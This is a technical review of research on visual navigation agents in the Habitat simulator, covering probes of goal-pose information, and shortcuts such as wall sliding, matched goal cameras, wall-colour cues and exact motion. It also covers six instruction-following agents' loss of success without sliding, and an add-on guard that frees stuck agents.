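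Bono and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they pre-trained DEBiT on pose and visibility without first training it on cross-view completion, its two largest versions got about 40% of poses right within the strict limits, more than twice the best score of any reward-trained encoder in the table. Yet agents using them succeeded in only 11.8% and 23.6% of episodes. These agents had only 100 million steps of navigation training, which may account for part of the gap. Among fully pre-trained versions, pose accuracy rose from 80.3% in the smallest to 97.5% in the largest, while navigation success rose only from 79.3% to 82.0%. Once an agent can locate the goal fairly well, more precision seems to improve success only slightly.

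### Why pose scores and success can differ

The heads may cause part of the mismatch. Each has about 3 million parameters, mostly in a layer of 1,024 units that processes the whole image at once. To keep the heads the same size for encoders with different feature grids, the researchers varied the amount of compression per grid location from encoder to encoder. The head keeps 192 numbers per location for convolutional encoders with space-to-depth, but only 16 for those without it. This compression may discard some of the pose information in plain channel stacking.

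The claimed correlation looks better among encoders with the same type of head, where channel stacking always scores at least as high as late fusion. However, its lead within the looser limits ranges from 0.1 to 12 points and has little relation to its lead in success.

The type of probe can change the result a great deal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed language models navigating grid worlds. A small neural network recovered the contents of about 70% of cells from the models' internal states, while a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, recovered 39.1%. A low score may therefore mean that the probe could not read information that was present. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives the same warning about its own probes, some of which failed to train reliably.

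A powerful probe has the opposite problem, because it can learn the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from a language model's features, then trained the same kinds of probe to predict a random label given to each word. The random labels are unrelated to language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A small neural network reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, while a linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore better evidence of what the features contain.

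The hidden layer in that neural network had 1,000 units, about as many as in the pose heads. Testing in new buildings stops a pose head from scoring well just by memorising its training images, but the head could still learn much of pose estimation by itself.

This matters most for late fusion, where the encoder never compares the images. The head receives features of both images and must compare them itself. It can learn to do so from millions of pairs with correct answers, while the part of the agent that chooses actions learned only from reward. Late fusion's pose score may therefore show how well a network can use these features when trained on correct answers, while its 12.5% success rate may show how well the agent learned to use them.

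The action part also receives less information than the head. The head takes as input the grid of features near the end of a convolutional encoder. Before this grid reaches the agent's memory, a further layer shrinks it to 128 numbers, or to two lists of 128 numbers in late fusion, which may remove information that the head can use.

Probing an encoder with random weights in the same way would give a cleaner baseline. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used this kind of control in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained a network to predict a building's floor plan from the memory of an agent that had just walked through it. The overlap between the predicted and real free space was 32.5% of their combined area for a trained agent, and 12.5% for an untrained agent led along the same route. The difference between these figures is stronger evidence of an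 effect of training than the 32.5% alone.

### Finding the goal without knowing its pose

An agent may also navigate well without the information the pose scores measure. Both scores require the goal camera's rotation as well as its position, but the agent only has to reach the goal, and Bono and colleagues note that the rotation is not useful for navigation. An encoder that located the goal perfectly but always misjudged which way its camera faced would score zero. Separate scores for direction, distance and rotation would show that only the rotation was wrong.

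The agent may be able to find the goal without estimating its distance or angle. Channel stacking makes it easy to detect how closely the current view matches the goal photograph. An agent could turn until the match improves, walk forward, and turn again when the match gets worse, using its memory to track these changes. The probe would miss this strategy because it tests one pair of images at a time.

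Such a strategy would work best close to the goal, where the two images overlap. This fits a criticism in *AnyImageNav* that agents trained from images to actions get worse at judging how near the goal is as their view diverges from the photograph. The strategy would also help explain how plain channel stacking can reach goals so often with such a low pose score, although nobody has tested this explanation on these agents.

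A probe may read information that plays no part in the agent's decisions. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a language model had given a wrong answer. In one setting, a linear probe could still read the correct answer from the model's final layer 73.9% of the time.

A better test of whether the agent uses the information is to change it and watch what the agent does. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) applies this test to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers find the direction in the agent's features that represents a given state, shift the features along it, and check whether the agent's preferred action changes as predicted. They compare this with an equally large shift in a random direction. Changing the information can have little effect even when a probe works well. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage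 Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could read a speaker's emotion from certain features, but replacing those features usually had little effect on the model's answer.

Monaci and colleagues report no test of this kind. One could shift an image-goal agent's features so that the head predicts that the goal is on the left instead of the right, then see whether the agent turns left. If it did, the agent would be using the pose information that the probe reads.

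### What other navigation agents remember

Other researchers have probed the memory of navigation agents, which combines information from many steps, and tested whether the agents use that information. Most of this work concerns point-goal agents, which are told where the goal is, so it can't show whether an agent has learned to compare images.

Wijmans and colleagues studied agents that had no camera and sensed only their own movement. The agents reached 95.1% of goals in unfamiliar buildings. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe of their memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision.

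The researchers then copied an agent's memory at the end of an episode into a second agent, trained to use such memories, and sent it on the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts that the first had missed and reached an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. Memories from an untrained agent helped no more than a blank memory. The copied memory therefore held information about the building that another agent could use.

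By contrast, Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a readable map in the memories of agents with a depth camera, although these agents reach about as many goals as blind ones and take shorter routes. The researchers suspect that sight allows simpler solutions that don't require a map. Plain channel stacking may be a similar case, in which an agent performs well without a representation researchers expected it to need.

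*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied a point-goal agent that controlled a fast-moving physical robot in 262 episodes. The agent had trained in a version of Habitat with realistic acceleration and braking. The robot had a camera and sensors that measured its wheel movements and its distance to obstacles.

A linear probe of this agent's memory predicted the robot's position about six seconds ahead with an average error of 0.77 m in unfamiliar simulated buildings. The memory must therefore contain information about how the robot moves, and probably about where the agent intends to go. The error fell to 0.44 m when the probe also received the goal and the action just before the predicted moment, but some of the information then came from those inputs instead of the memory. Because a steadily moving robot is fairly easy to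 predict, these results are better evidence that the agent keeps track of its motion than that it plans.

Another probe produced a map of free space in a 3 m square around the robot. The probe was trained only in simulation, but its maps matched the real building well, even near doors and glass walls. They were least accurate in areas outside the view of the robot's sensors.

Janny and colleagues tested whether the agent used its memory by erasing it at regular intervals. Erasing it every three seconds lowered success by 25 percentage points, because the agent forgot where it had already been and got stuck. This shows that the agent uses its memory, but not which of the memory's contents it relies on.

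They also replaced each of the agent's inputs in turn with data from other scenes and measured the effect on success. Wheel movements and obstacle distances mattered most, and colour images mattered much less. A camera may matter more when a robot has no separate distance sensor. In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) examined a robot that used a colour and depth camera together with an estimate of the goal's direction and distance. They calculated how strongly each part of the image influenced the next action. In the episodes they show, the image had most influence when boxes blocked the way or the robot was about to turn. The same boxes had little influence when they were visible but not in the way.

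Janny and colleagues found no evidence that their agent made correct long-term plans. It sometimes committed to a long route that a person would quickly have seen was useless. It also depended heavily on the position estimate it received. When the researchers replaced an estimate based on laser measurements with a less reliable one based on camera images, success fell by more than half. They conclude that reward alone had not taught the agent to locate itself by sight. But unlike an image-goal agent, which has only its camera, this agent received its position throughout training, so it had little need to learn that skill.

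## Matched cameras, room regularities and exact motion as further shortcuts

Simulators help agents in other ways besides letting them slide along walls. In the standard image-goal task, the goal photograph comes from a camera identical to the agent's own, and every unobstructed step and turn is exact. Training homes may share visual features, such as tiled floors in every kitchen. Point-goal agents usually also receive their exact position. An agent can rely on any of these instead of learning a skill it would need in a real building.

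As with sliding, a lower score after one of these conditions changes doesn't prove that the agent was using a shortcut, because the change may remove information that any agent would need. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger if the agent's mistakes follow the old cue, or if an agent trained without that cue performs much better after the same change.

### Goal photographs from the robot's own camera

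If the agent's camera has the same height, tilt and field of view as the camera that took the goal photograph, an object looks the same size in both images whenever the cameras are equally far from it. An agent that reaches the goal and faces the right way sees almost exactly the goal photograph. It can therefore judge distance by comparing sizes, and recognise its arrival by comparing the images pixel by pixel, without learning to allow for a different camera.

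This comparison is misleading when the goal camera's field of view differs from the agent's. Suppose the goal camera is 2 m from a door 0.8 m wide. In an image 112 pixels wide, the door takes up 22 pixels with a 90° field of view but only 13 with a 120° field of view. In the agent's own 90° camera, the door is 13 pixels wide from about 3.5 m away. An agent that relies on the cameras matching will therefore stop about 1.5 m short of the goal camera's position and fail.

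Krantz and colleagues argued that the goal image should reflect the person giving the task, not the robot, because requiring users to take photographs with the robot's camera at the robot's height would be limiting. Their benchmark therefore varies the goal camera's height from 0.8 to 1.5 m, its field of view from 60° to 120°, and its pitch from −5° to 5°.

Sun and colleagues applied these ranges to FGPrompt, which had trained only with matched cameras. Channel stacking succeeded in 64.6% of episodes and mid fusion in 70.2%. Qin and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on FGPrompt and on their own agent, RSRNav:

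| Agent | Tested by | Training steps | Success, matched cameras | Success, altered goal camera | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt, channel stacking | Sun and colleagues | Probably 50 million | 78.9% | 64.6% | 14.3 |
| FGPrompt, mid fusion | Sun and colleagues | Probably 50 million | 77.3% | 70.2% | 7.1 |
| FGPrompt, channel stacking | Qin and colleagues | Probably 500 million | 90.4% | 76.0% | 14.4 |
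| FGPrompt, mid fusion | Qin and colleagues | Probably 500 million | 90.7% | 69.2% | 21.5 |
| RSRNav | Qin and colleagues | 100 million | 86.2% | 69.2% | 17.0 |
| RSRNav | Qin and colleagues | 400 million | 91.1% | 83.2% | 7.9 |

The training length in the first two rows is inferred from the late-fusion agent's score in the same test. That agent scored 12.1%, close to the 13.0% that late fusion reached with matched cameras after 50 million steps.

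Sun and colleagues concluded that mid fusion works better with unfamiliar goal cameras, but the later figures reverse the order. If the training lengths are right, longer training improved mid fusion by 13 points with matched cameras and not at all with altered ones, which may mean it had learned to rely on the match. RSRNav improved more with altered cameras (14 points) than with matched ones (5 points). Qin and colleagues argue that the similarity scores RSRNav's policy receives depend less on viewpoint than the images' own features do.

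These agents kept 76% to 91% of their success after a moderate change of camera, so most of their ability to compare images carried over. The losses were larger in unfamiliar types of building. RSRNav lost 10 points in Matterport3D and 13 in HM3D, while FGPrompt lost 20 and 21.

Qin and colleagues also tilted the goal camera by up to 45°, which reduced success on Gibson to 40.2% for RSRNav and 31.2% for FGPrompt. These low scores are harder to interpret, because even an agent that accounted perfectly for the tilt would have less information to use. In a square image with a 90° field of view, a 45° tilt puts the horizon at the edge, so the photograph may show little except floor or ceiling.

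The same problem affects FGPrompt's sharpest drop in success. Sun and colleagues trained agents on the standard task in HM3D and tested them on Krantz and colleagues' photographs of particular objects. Agents using channel stacking succeeded in 3.4% of episodes, and those using mid fusion in 9.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to both the unfamiliar perspectives and the longer episodes.

The definition of success may have mattered too. Krantz and colleagues' benchmark requires the agent to stop within about 1 m of the object's edge, rather than where the photographer stood, as in the standard task. The photographs are taken from up to 2 m from the object's centre, so if Sun and colleagues used this rule, an agent could stop exactly where it was trained to and still fail. The test therefore provides little evidence about camera matching on its own.

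### Training with mismatched cameras

None of these tests shows how well an agent could do if trained with varied goal cameras. Some evidence comes from a related task, in which a robot follows a route recorded as a series of photographs. *Learning to Localize Reference Trajectories in Image-Space for Visual Navigation* (Busch, Vahs and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems when the robot's camera matched the one that recorded the route and when it differed in height, field of view and image shape.

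On Gibson, a camera mismatch cut the success rate of ViNT, a navigation model trained on recorded robot journeys, from 70.4% to 21.1%. Busch and colleagues' own system, LoTIS, fell only from 94.7% to 83.6%. They attribute the difference to training. ViNT learns which movements lead from one image to another, so each pair of training images must come from a journey a robot made, and therefore from the same camera. LoTIS predicts where the recorded route would appear in the robot's current view. It needs no record of movements, so its training pairs can combine images from different journeys and cameras.

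LoTIS also processes the whole route at once, which may contribute to its advantage. With an obstacle-avoidance routine, a version that encoded each photograph separately lost only 4 points on Gibson, from 95.4% to 91.4%. That version lost 15 points on HM3D. Mismatched images therefore contain enough information to navigate by, and much of ViNT's loss probably reflects what it had learned. The size of ViNT's loss is less certain because the mismatched condition also rotated the route photographs slightly.

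Most of LoTIS's remaining difficulty came from missing information rather than a shortcut, because large differences in camera height often put the route outside the robot's view.

### Changes to the robot's own camera

Agents can also be sensitive to their own camera without a goal photograph to match. With a level camera, a point on the floor appears f · h / x pixels below the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels, h the camera's height and x the distance ahead. In a 112-pixel image with a 90° field of view, f is 56, so if the camera is 1 m above the floor, the base of an obstacle 2 m ahead appears 28 pixels below the centre. Tilting the camera down by 10° moves that point up to 17 pixels below the centre, where a level camera would show a point on the floor 3.4 m away. An agent trained with a level camera may therefore turn too late.

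In *CanonNav*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested point-goal agents with 18 combinations of camera height, tilt and field of view. On 20 m stretches of a simulated city, changing the tilt lowered success by 24.66 points for LiMo and 50.34 points for ViPlanner, but raised it by 9.80 points for NavDP.

CanonNav changed by only 1.17 points. It first warps each image to look as if a standard level camera had taken it and measures distances in multiples of the camera's height. Without these corrections, its average success over the 18 cameras on the same stretches fell from 86.4% to 77.1%.

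ViPlanner's loss of 50 points is better described as ordinary sensitivity than as a shortcut, even though it is more than twice FGPrompt's largest loss under moderate changes to the goal camera. ViPlanner had learned to steer, but its steering did not suit every way of mounting the camera. The corrections in CanonNav require the camera's height, tilt and lens properties, which a robot's builder can measure once. But a goal photograph may come from a new and unknown camera every time, so an agent that takes instructions from people has to handle the mismatch itself.

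### Wall colour as a substitute for the room

In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) deliberately introduced a regularity in how rooms look to test whether agents would exploit it. Their agent, EmbCLIP, had to find a named object in a simulated three-room house. It learned from rewards, using frozen image features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text.

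In all 20 training houses, kitchens had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue. Each target object belonged in one kind of room, as a fridge does in a kitchen or a bed in a bedroom. The agent was meant to learn these pairings, but it could identify a kitchen either by its contents or just by its red walls.

The researchers made everything except the layout as uniform as possible. Every object of a given type looked the same, each house contained one of each target, and no house had windows or wall decorations. They then tested the agent in five new layouts, first with the usual colours and then with one, two or three rooms repainted. They ran 1,080 episodes for each case.

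Repainting only the target's room reduced success from 68% to 30% and SPL from 0.39 to 0.13. The new colour was always one of the three from training, but a bedroom with red walls was still a new combination, and the agent might simply have struggled with rooms that looked odd.

Comparing two kinds of repainting makes that explanation less likely. "Deceptive" repainting gave a different room the colour that the agent associated with the target, while "nondeceptive" repainting left no room with that colour. Deceptive repainting reduced performance more, even when nondeceptive repainting changed more rooms, and it made episodes shorter. In one example, an agent that should have searched the bedroom went to a green living room, saw the sofa and ended the episode without looking in the bedroom. When no room was green, it explored much of the house before failing.

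The agent's mistakes followed the colour, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. The goal-camera tests do not provide this kind of evidence, because they report how often agents failed but not whether their stopping points fit a mistaken assumption that the cameras matched. A test could check this, because an agent making that assumption should consistently stop too far from the objects in the photograph when the goal camera is wide-angle, and too close when it is narrow-angle.

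There were only 20 training houses, and colour was a perfect guide in all of them. The experiment therefore shows that an agent will take such a shortcut when one is available, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training homes contain one. Hoftijzer and colleagues suggest that less obvious regularities may exist. In the computer-generated houses they used, some small objects always sit on larger ones, such as a pen on a desk, so an agent might never learn to look for a pen on the floor.

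### Removing the colour cue

The researchers' remedy varies the wall colour in the agent's image features without repainting anything. CLIP represents text and images in the same form, so the difference between its features for "a photo of a red wall" and "a photo of a blue wall" roughly represents a change from blue to red. During training, the agent receives

I′ = I + α · (Tᵢ − Tⱼ)

where I stands for the features of the current image, Tᵢ and Tⱼ for the text features of two different wall colours, and α for the strength of the change, set at 50. With three colours there are six possible changes, and the agent gets a random one at each step. Colour then becomes an unreliable guide to the room, while the rest of the image remains useful.

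The method needed a different version of EmbCLIP, which scored lower to begin with. Repainting the target's room reduced this version's success from 45% to 14% without the method, and from 39% to 30% with it. The paper emphasises the relative drops of 69% and 23%, but the second looks smaller partly because the agent using the method started lower. The clearer benefit is that the method doubled success in repainted houses, though it reduced success by 6 points in houses with the usual colours.

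This remedy works only if someone has noticed the regularity and can describe it in words. Hoftijzer and colleagues acknowledge that randomly repainting the walls during training would be simpler where the simulator allows it. Neither approach would prevent an agent from relying on sliding, because sliding comes from the rules of movement and not from how a room looks.

### Exact steps and a perfect position sensor

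When Habitat adds no noise to movement, a forward step is exactly 0.25 m and a turn is exactly 10° or 30°, unless the agent hits something. An agent that remembers its actions could therefore track its position by adding them up. A real robot's wheels slip, and its turns vary with the floor. If ten turns each overshoot by 1°, an agent that only counts turns will be wrong about its heading by 10°. After it then moves 6 m forward, it will be about 1 m to one side of where it thinks it is. To correct such errors, it needs visual odometry, which means estimating its own movement from the changes between successive images.

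Point-goal agents usually get more help than image-goal agents like FGPrompt, which benefit from exact motion but have no sensor that locates the goal. *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (2020) explains that the simulated position sensor, called GPS+Compass, continually gives the point-goal agent a perfect estimate of where the goal is relative to itself. The agent can tell from this estimate alone when to stop.

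The Habitat Challenge removed both kinds of help from its point-goal track in 2020. The new rules also added noise to the camera images, changed the sliding rule and made each turn wider (*Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, 2020). Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* that agents' success rate fell from 99.6% under idealised conditions to 0.3% under the new rules. The winning 2020 entry reached 29.0%.

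The missing sensor caused nearly all of this collapse. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) gave an agent perfect positioning but kept the noise and kept sliding disabled. After billions of training steps, the agent succeeded in 99.8% of episodes. Zhao and colleagues got 97% in a similar test.

These results also help to explain how sliding affects image-goal agents. An agent trained by reward can learn to deal with walls almost perfectly without sliding if it always knows where the goal is. The comparison is not exact, because Partsey and colleagues' agent had far more training than the image-goal agents and turned 30° at a time. But DEBiT also learned well without sliding once it had a good way of locating the goal.

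Noisy motion still made routes less efficient. Even a planner with a complete map reached an SPL of only 84%, compared with 80% for Partsey and colleagues' agent. Shortest paths run close to obstacles, so a small error can push the robot into one, and without sliding it then has to turn away. Zhao and colleagues found that about 11% of actions led to collisions when a simulated robot with noisy motion tried to follow shortest paths. Exact motion prevents many of these collisions, and sliding keeps the rest from slowing the agent much.

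The position sensor's readings were part of the task, and the agents used them as intended, so calling the sensor a shortcut would be misleading. Navigation is much harder to learn without it. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier agent that trained without the sensor for 2.5 billion steps and reached an SPL of only 15%, even though its movements and images had no noise. A score of 99.6% with the sensor does not show that an agent can keep track of its position by sight.

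Researchers restored most of the lost performance by training a separate network for visual odometry, because the agents could already navigate buildings and only needed a substitute for the sensor. The network estimates how the robot moved between two successive images and updates the goal's position. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on a million image pairs labelled with the true motion. With this network in place of the sensor, an existing agent reached 69.8% success without further training, and 71.7% after brief fine-tuning. Partsey and colleagues used a larger network and five million pairs to reach 94% on the 2021 challenge.

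The substitute was less reliable outside the scans it had trained on. When Partsey and colleagues moved their agent from Gibson to Matterport3D, its success rate fell from 96.0% to 79.4%. With perfect positioning, it fell only from 99.8% to 94.4%. On a physical LoCoBot, the agent covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average but succeeded in only one of nine trials, mainly because it had trouble stopping within the required 0.36 m.

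## The same dependence in agents that follow spoken-style instructions

Agents that follow written directions through a building also depend on sliding, even though most of them did not learn from reward. Pham and colleagues ran six published agents in Habitat with sliding on and off, without retraining them. Turning sliding off lowered success by 12 to 36 percentage points. Much of this loss came from agents getting stuck against obstacles. An add-on that turned agents away from obstacles recovered 49% to 81% of the loss in the five agents tested with it.

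### Six agents under both rules

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task in its current form. The agent receives directions like those a person might give, for example to walk down a hall, turn left at a desk and stop by the kettle in the kitchen. Earlier versions let agents jump between fixed viewpoints, on average 2.25 m apart, so they could not hit anything. The paper replaced the jumps with steps of 0.25 m and turns of 15°, so a route takes about 56 actions on average.

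Pham and colleagues used all 1,839 episodes set in unfamiliar buildings from R2R-CE, a widely used collection of such directions. An episode is a success if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal and within 500 actions. Each agent attempted the same episodes in the same order, with the same random seed, under both rules:

| Agent | Type | Success, sliding on | Success, sliding off | Points lost | Share of success kept |
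|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | Vision-language model that outputs movements | 67.5% | 31.4% | 36.1 | 47% |
| ETP-R1 | Planner that picks points on a map it builds | 64.6% | 50.5% | 14.1 | 78% |
| ETPNav | Planner that picks points on a map it builds | 56.9% | 41.5% | 15.4 | 73% |
| StreamVLN | Vision-language model that outputs movements | 56.0% | 27.7% | 28.3 | 49% |
| CMA | Recurrent network from 2020 | 30.2% | 12.1% | 18.1 | 40% |
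| Seq2Seq | Recurrent network from 2020 | 22.1% | 10.4% | 11.7 | 47% |

With this many paired episodes, chance can't plausibly explain any of the drops. Disallowing sliding also moves OmniNav from first place to third. The image-goal agents that lost sliding after training kept about 65% of their success. The two planners kept a larger share than that, and the other four agents kept a smaller one.

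The planners did much worse on a second benchmark, RxR-CE, which has longer routes. Without sliding, ETPNav fell from 58.0% to 23.4% and ETP-R1 from 64.4% to 24.9%. The agent's body is also wider there, 0.36 m instead of 0.2 m, so it has less room in doorways.

Pham and colleagues modified two of the agents they tested. They made OmniNav walk to its chosen points in ordinary steps instead of jumping there. They also disabled ETPNav's built-in escape routine, which works only with controllers that carry out multi-step plans. The published version of ETPNav would probably lose less performance without sliding.

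Pham and colleagues found only three papers in their survey that report standard results on this task and state the sliding setting. Readers can't safely infer the setting from the task either, because the official settings differ between the two benchmarks. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) lists sliding as on for R2R-CE and off for RxR-CE. Someone used to other kinds of navigation research could easily assume the wrong setting, since five of the six projects that Monaci and colleagues checked turn sliding off.

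### Contact during successful episodes

Habitat's collision flag marks any forward step that the navigation mesh shortened, but not every navigation program gives researchers access to it. Some programs instead infer a collision when the agent tries to move forward but stays in place. Pham and colleagues reproduced this method, counting a collision if a forward step moved the agent less than 0.1 mm.

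The method works poorly with sliding on, because an agent that slides along a wall is still moving. To move less than 0.1 mm on a straight wall, the agent would have to hit it within about 0.02° of head-on. The method found no contact in 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes in which Habitat flagged contact. For ETP-R1, it found contact in 6.4% of successful episodes, while Habitat flagged it in 41.7%.

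According to Habitat's flag, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each agent's successes on R2R-CE included contact. OmniNav had the highest success rate and the highest share of successes with contact. On RxR-CE, the share was nearly 80% for both planners.

In successful episodes with collisions, the first one typically came 32% to 46% of the way through, well before the agent arrived. ETP-R1 averaged five collisions in these episodes, with a median of three.

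Successes with contact were much more likely to become failures when sliding was turned off. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of them did, compared with 11% to 42% of contact-free successes.

The second range is surprisingly high. The sliding setting only matters when an agent hits something, so a contact-free episode should play out the same way under both rules. Something else must have differed between the runs, most likely the agent's random choices. Some of the successes with contact would therefore have failed on a second attempt anyway. The overall drop in success still stands, because random variation also turns some failures into successes.

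With sliding off, many agents spent much of their time pressing against obstacles. Pham and colleagues counted an agent as stuck if it made five forward attempts in a row without moving. This happened in 4% to 6% of episodes with sliding on and in 43% to 71% with it off. CMA averaged about 300 collisions per episode, out of a maximum of 500 actions.

### An add-on that frees stuck agents

An agent that fails without sliding may have misread its directions or may just be stuck. The add-on that Pham and colleagues built, which they call a guard, helps to tell the two apart. It gives the agent no information about the route, leaves its network unchanged and checks each forward step before the simulator carries it out:

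1. **Memory of blocked positions.** If a forward step moves the agent less than 1 cm, the guard records the position and heading. It then blocks any later attempt to step forward from almost the same position and heading.
2. **Depth check.** The guard uses depth images to measure the free space where the step would end. It blocks the step if the agent's body would come within 5 cm of an obstacle.
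3. **Escape.** After blocking a step, the guard looks for the smallest turn, up to 90° either way, that leads to a clear path two steps long. It turns the agent, takes one step and returns control. If no path is clear, it only turns the agent towards the most open direction.

Because the depth check can be wrong, the guard lets doubtful steps through after it has blocked three steps in a row or twelve in an episode. If the agent has already planned to stop, the guard carries out the stop instead of an escape.

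The guard raised success for every agent that Pham and colleagues tested with it. They did not test Seq2Seq:

| Agent | Success, sliding off | Success, sliding off with guard | Share of the loss recovered | Collisions per episode, without and with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 31.4% | 60.7% | 81% | 18.7 and 7.1 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% | 50.1% | 79% | 201.5 and 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1% | 24.7% | 70% | 299.8 and 6.3 |
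| ETPNav | 41.5% | 52.2% | 69% | 21.1 and 3.0 |
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% | 57.4% | 49% | 18.1 and 3.2 |
| ETPNav on RxR-CE | 23.4% | 49.7% | 76% | 82.7 and 4.6 |
| ETP-R1 on RxR-CE | 24.9% | 52.9% | 71% | 81.0 and 4.7 |

Most of the recovered successes came from episodes in which the agent had been stuck without the guard. These accounted for 79% of the net gain for StreamVLN and at least 93% for the others. The agents could evidently still follow the directions once they were free.

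Tests of the guard's parts on ETP-R1 support this. With only the memory of blocked positions, the agent reached 57.6% success, as high as with the full guard. Turning away after a failed step was enough to reach that rate, even though the agent still had to hit each obstacle once. The depth check alone raised success only to 52.9%, but it accounted for the increase in contact-free successes, from 29.1% to 39.2% of all episodes.

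Pham and colleagues also gave the guard the navigation mesh, which let it predict collisions almost perfectly. ETP-R1 then succeeded in 62.6% of episodes, only 2 points below its score with sliding on. The 49% that the ordinary guard recovered for this agent therefore probably underestimates how much the agent lost to obstacles.

However, the guard does more than free stuck agents. It chose between 8% and 20% of all actions on R2R-CE, and some of its turns may have helped the agent see more of the building. OmniNav gained 5.2 points even in episodes where it had never been stuck. Without the guard, OmniNav stops after making no progress for 25 decisions, and the guard kept some of those episodes going.

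With sliding on, the guard removed 58% to 88% of collisions for the four agents tested, while their success rates changed by less than one point. The agents could therefore succeed about as often with far fewer slides if something else steered them around obstacles. An earlier collision-avoidance method, *Safe-VLN* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), gave a similar result. It had agents choose another waypoint after a collision and used depth data to keep waypoints out of furniture. For ETPNav, its measure of collisions between waypoints fell from 14.0 to 4.3, but success rose only from 57.1% to 57.9%.

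### What the agents' own scores reveal about obstacles

If an agent could detect an upcoming collision, the scores it gives its possible actions might reflect this, for example by showing less certainty about moving forward. Pham and colleagues tested whether such signals could predict a collision within the next three actions. They rated the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

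The signals from the agents' scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.67 on R2R-CE. A result below 0.5 is still informative because the prediction can be reversed, but whether it needed reversing varied between agents and signals. Depth images scored 0.76 to 0.83, and the record of where the agent had previously stalled scored 0.86 to 0.98.

The agents also rarely scored a safe alternative nearly as highly as the action they chose. This happened in no more than 4% of the R2R-CE decisions where a collision was likely, so a guard that picked the agent's next-best option would have helped little. As the researchers point out, the agents may still represent obstacles internally, but this information does not reliably affect how they score their options.

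### Dependence without reward

Agents trained by reward can learn to steer into walls because sliding brings them closer to the goal, but most of these six agents don't fit that explanation. Krantz and colleagues trained Seq2Seq and CMA by imitation, first on correct routes and then with DAgger, a method in which the agent takes some of its own actions during training and learns the correct action for each position it reaches. ETPNav also learns from correct choices. According to Yue and colleagues, its training raises the score of the waypoint with the shortest path to the goal.

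StreamVLN and OmniNav appear to have learned in a similar way. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamVLN as learning actions from video and language, and OmniNav as training first on individual actions and then on waypoints. ETP-R1 is the exception because its training adds a reinforcement learning stage. It kept more of its success than ETPNav on R2R-CE but less on RxR-CE, so these results don't clearly show that reinforcement learning made the dependence worse.

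Imitation could produce the same weakness even though nothing in training rewards the agent for hitting walls. A demonstrator that follows the shortest path seldom gets stuck, so its routes contain few examples of how to get free. If the agent then practises with sliding on, its own mistakes rarely leave it stuck either, so it would reach the test without having learned to escape from a wall. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation.

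Systems with no navigation training in the simulator can depend on sliding too. *End-to-End Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2024) prompted a general vision-language model to search for objects in Habitat. The model succeeded in 50.4% of episodes with sliding on and 12.9% with it off, a larger drop than for any of the six instruction-following agents. Even a conventional path planner can collide repeatedly. When *ETPNav* used one to carry out its agent's plans on RxR-CE, the planner averaged about 232 collisions per episode.

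More capable models still hit obstacles, but they fail more often for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues gave general-purpose models a camera view and the four basic actions on 100 R2R-CE episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.0% and 82.3%. These scores are comparable with those of the six agents only if both tests used the same collision rule. The software reported every requested step as completed, even when the agent had not moved, so a model could detect an obstacle only by comparing images.

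In one run, Opus 5.5 failed 18 episodes. Forward steps were blocked without warning in 10 of them, but obstacles were the main cause of only two failures. In 11 of the failures, the model committed to a wrong route or kept searching in the wrong area. Opus 5.5 made these diagnoses itself from the logs and images, and no person checked them independently.

### Training without sliding and other gaps

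Pham and colleagues did not retrain any agent with sliding off, so their figures reflect both the added difficulty of the task without sliding and the agents' lack of training for it. Two earlier studies on RxR-CE suggest that the gap is much smaller when agents train without sliding and have an escape routine.

*Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* reports success rates of 31.4% and 33.3% for two agents with sliding, and 26.6% and 27.1% without it. The agents without sliding also had a simple escape function and slightly different training. An and colleagues report a success rate of 52.0% when their agent was trained and tested with sliding, 7 points higher than when it was trained and tested without sliding but had an escape routine. These gaps of 5 to 7 points are far smaller than the planners' losses of 35 and 40 points on the same benchmark. But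 escape routines helped free the agents in both studies, so neither shows how well an instruction-following agent can learn to free itself.

The collision flag is also a limited measure of safety, because it records nothing about speed, force or damage and can't register people or objects that are missing from the mesh. Some edges of the mesh have no visible surface, so even an agent with perfect sight could run into them. With sliding off, about half or more of the collisions that remained under the guard happened when the guard's own escape step hit an edge that the depth images did not show.

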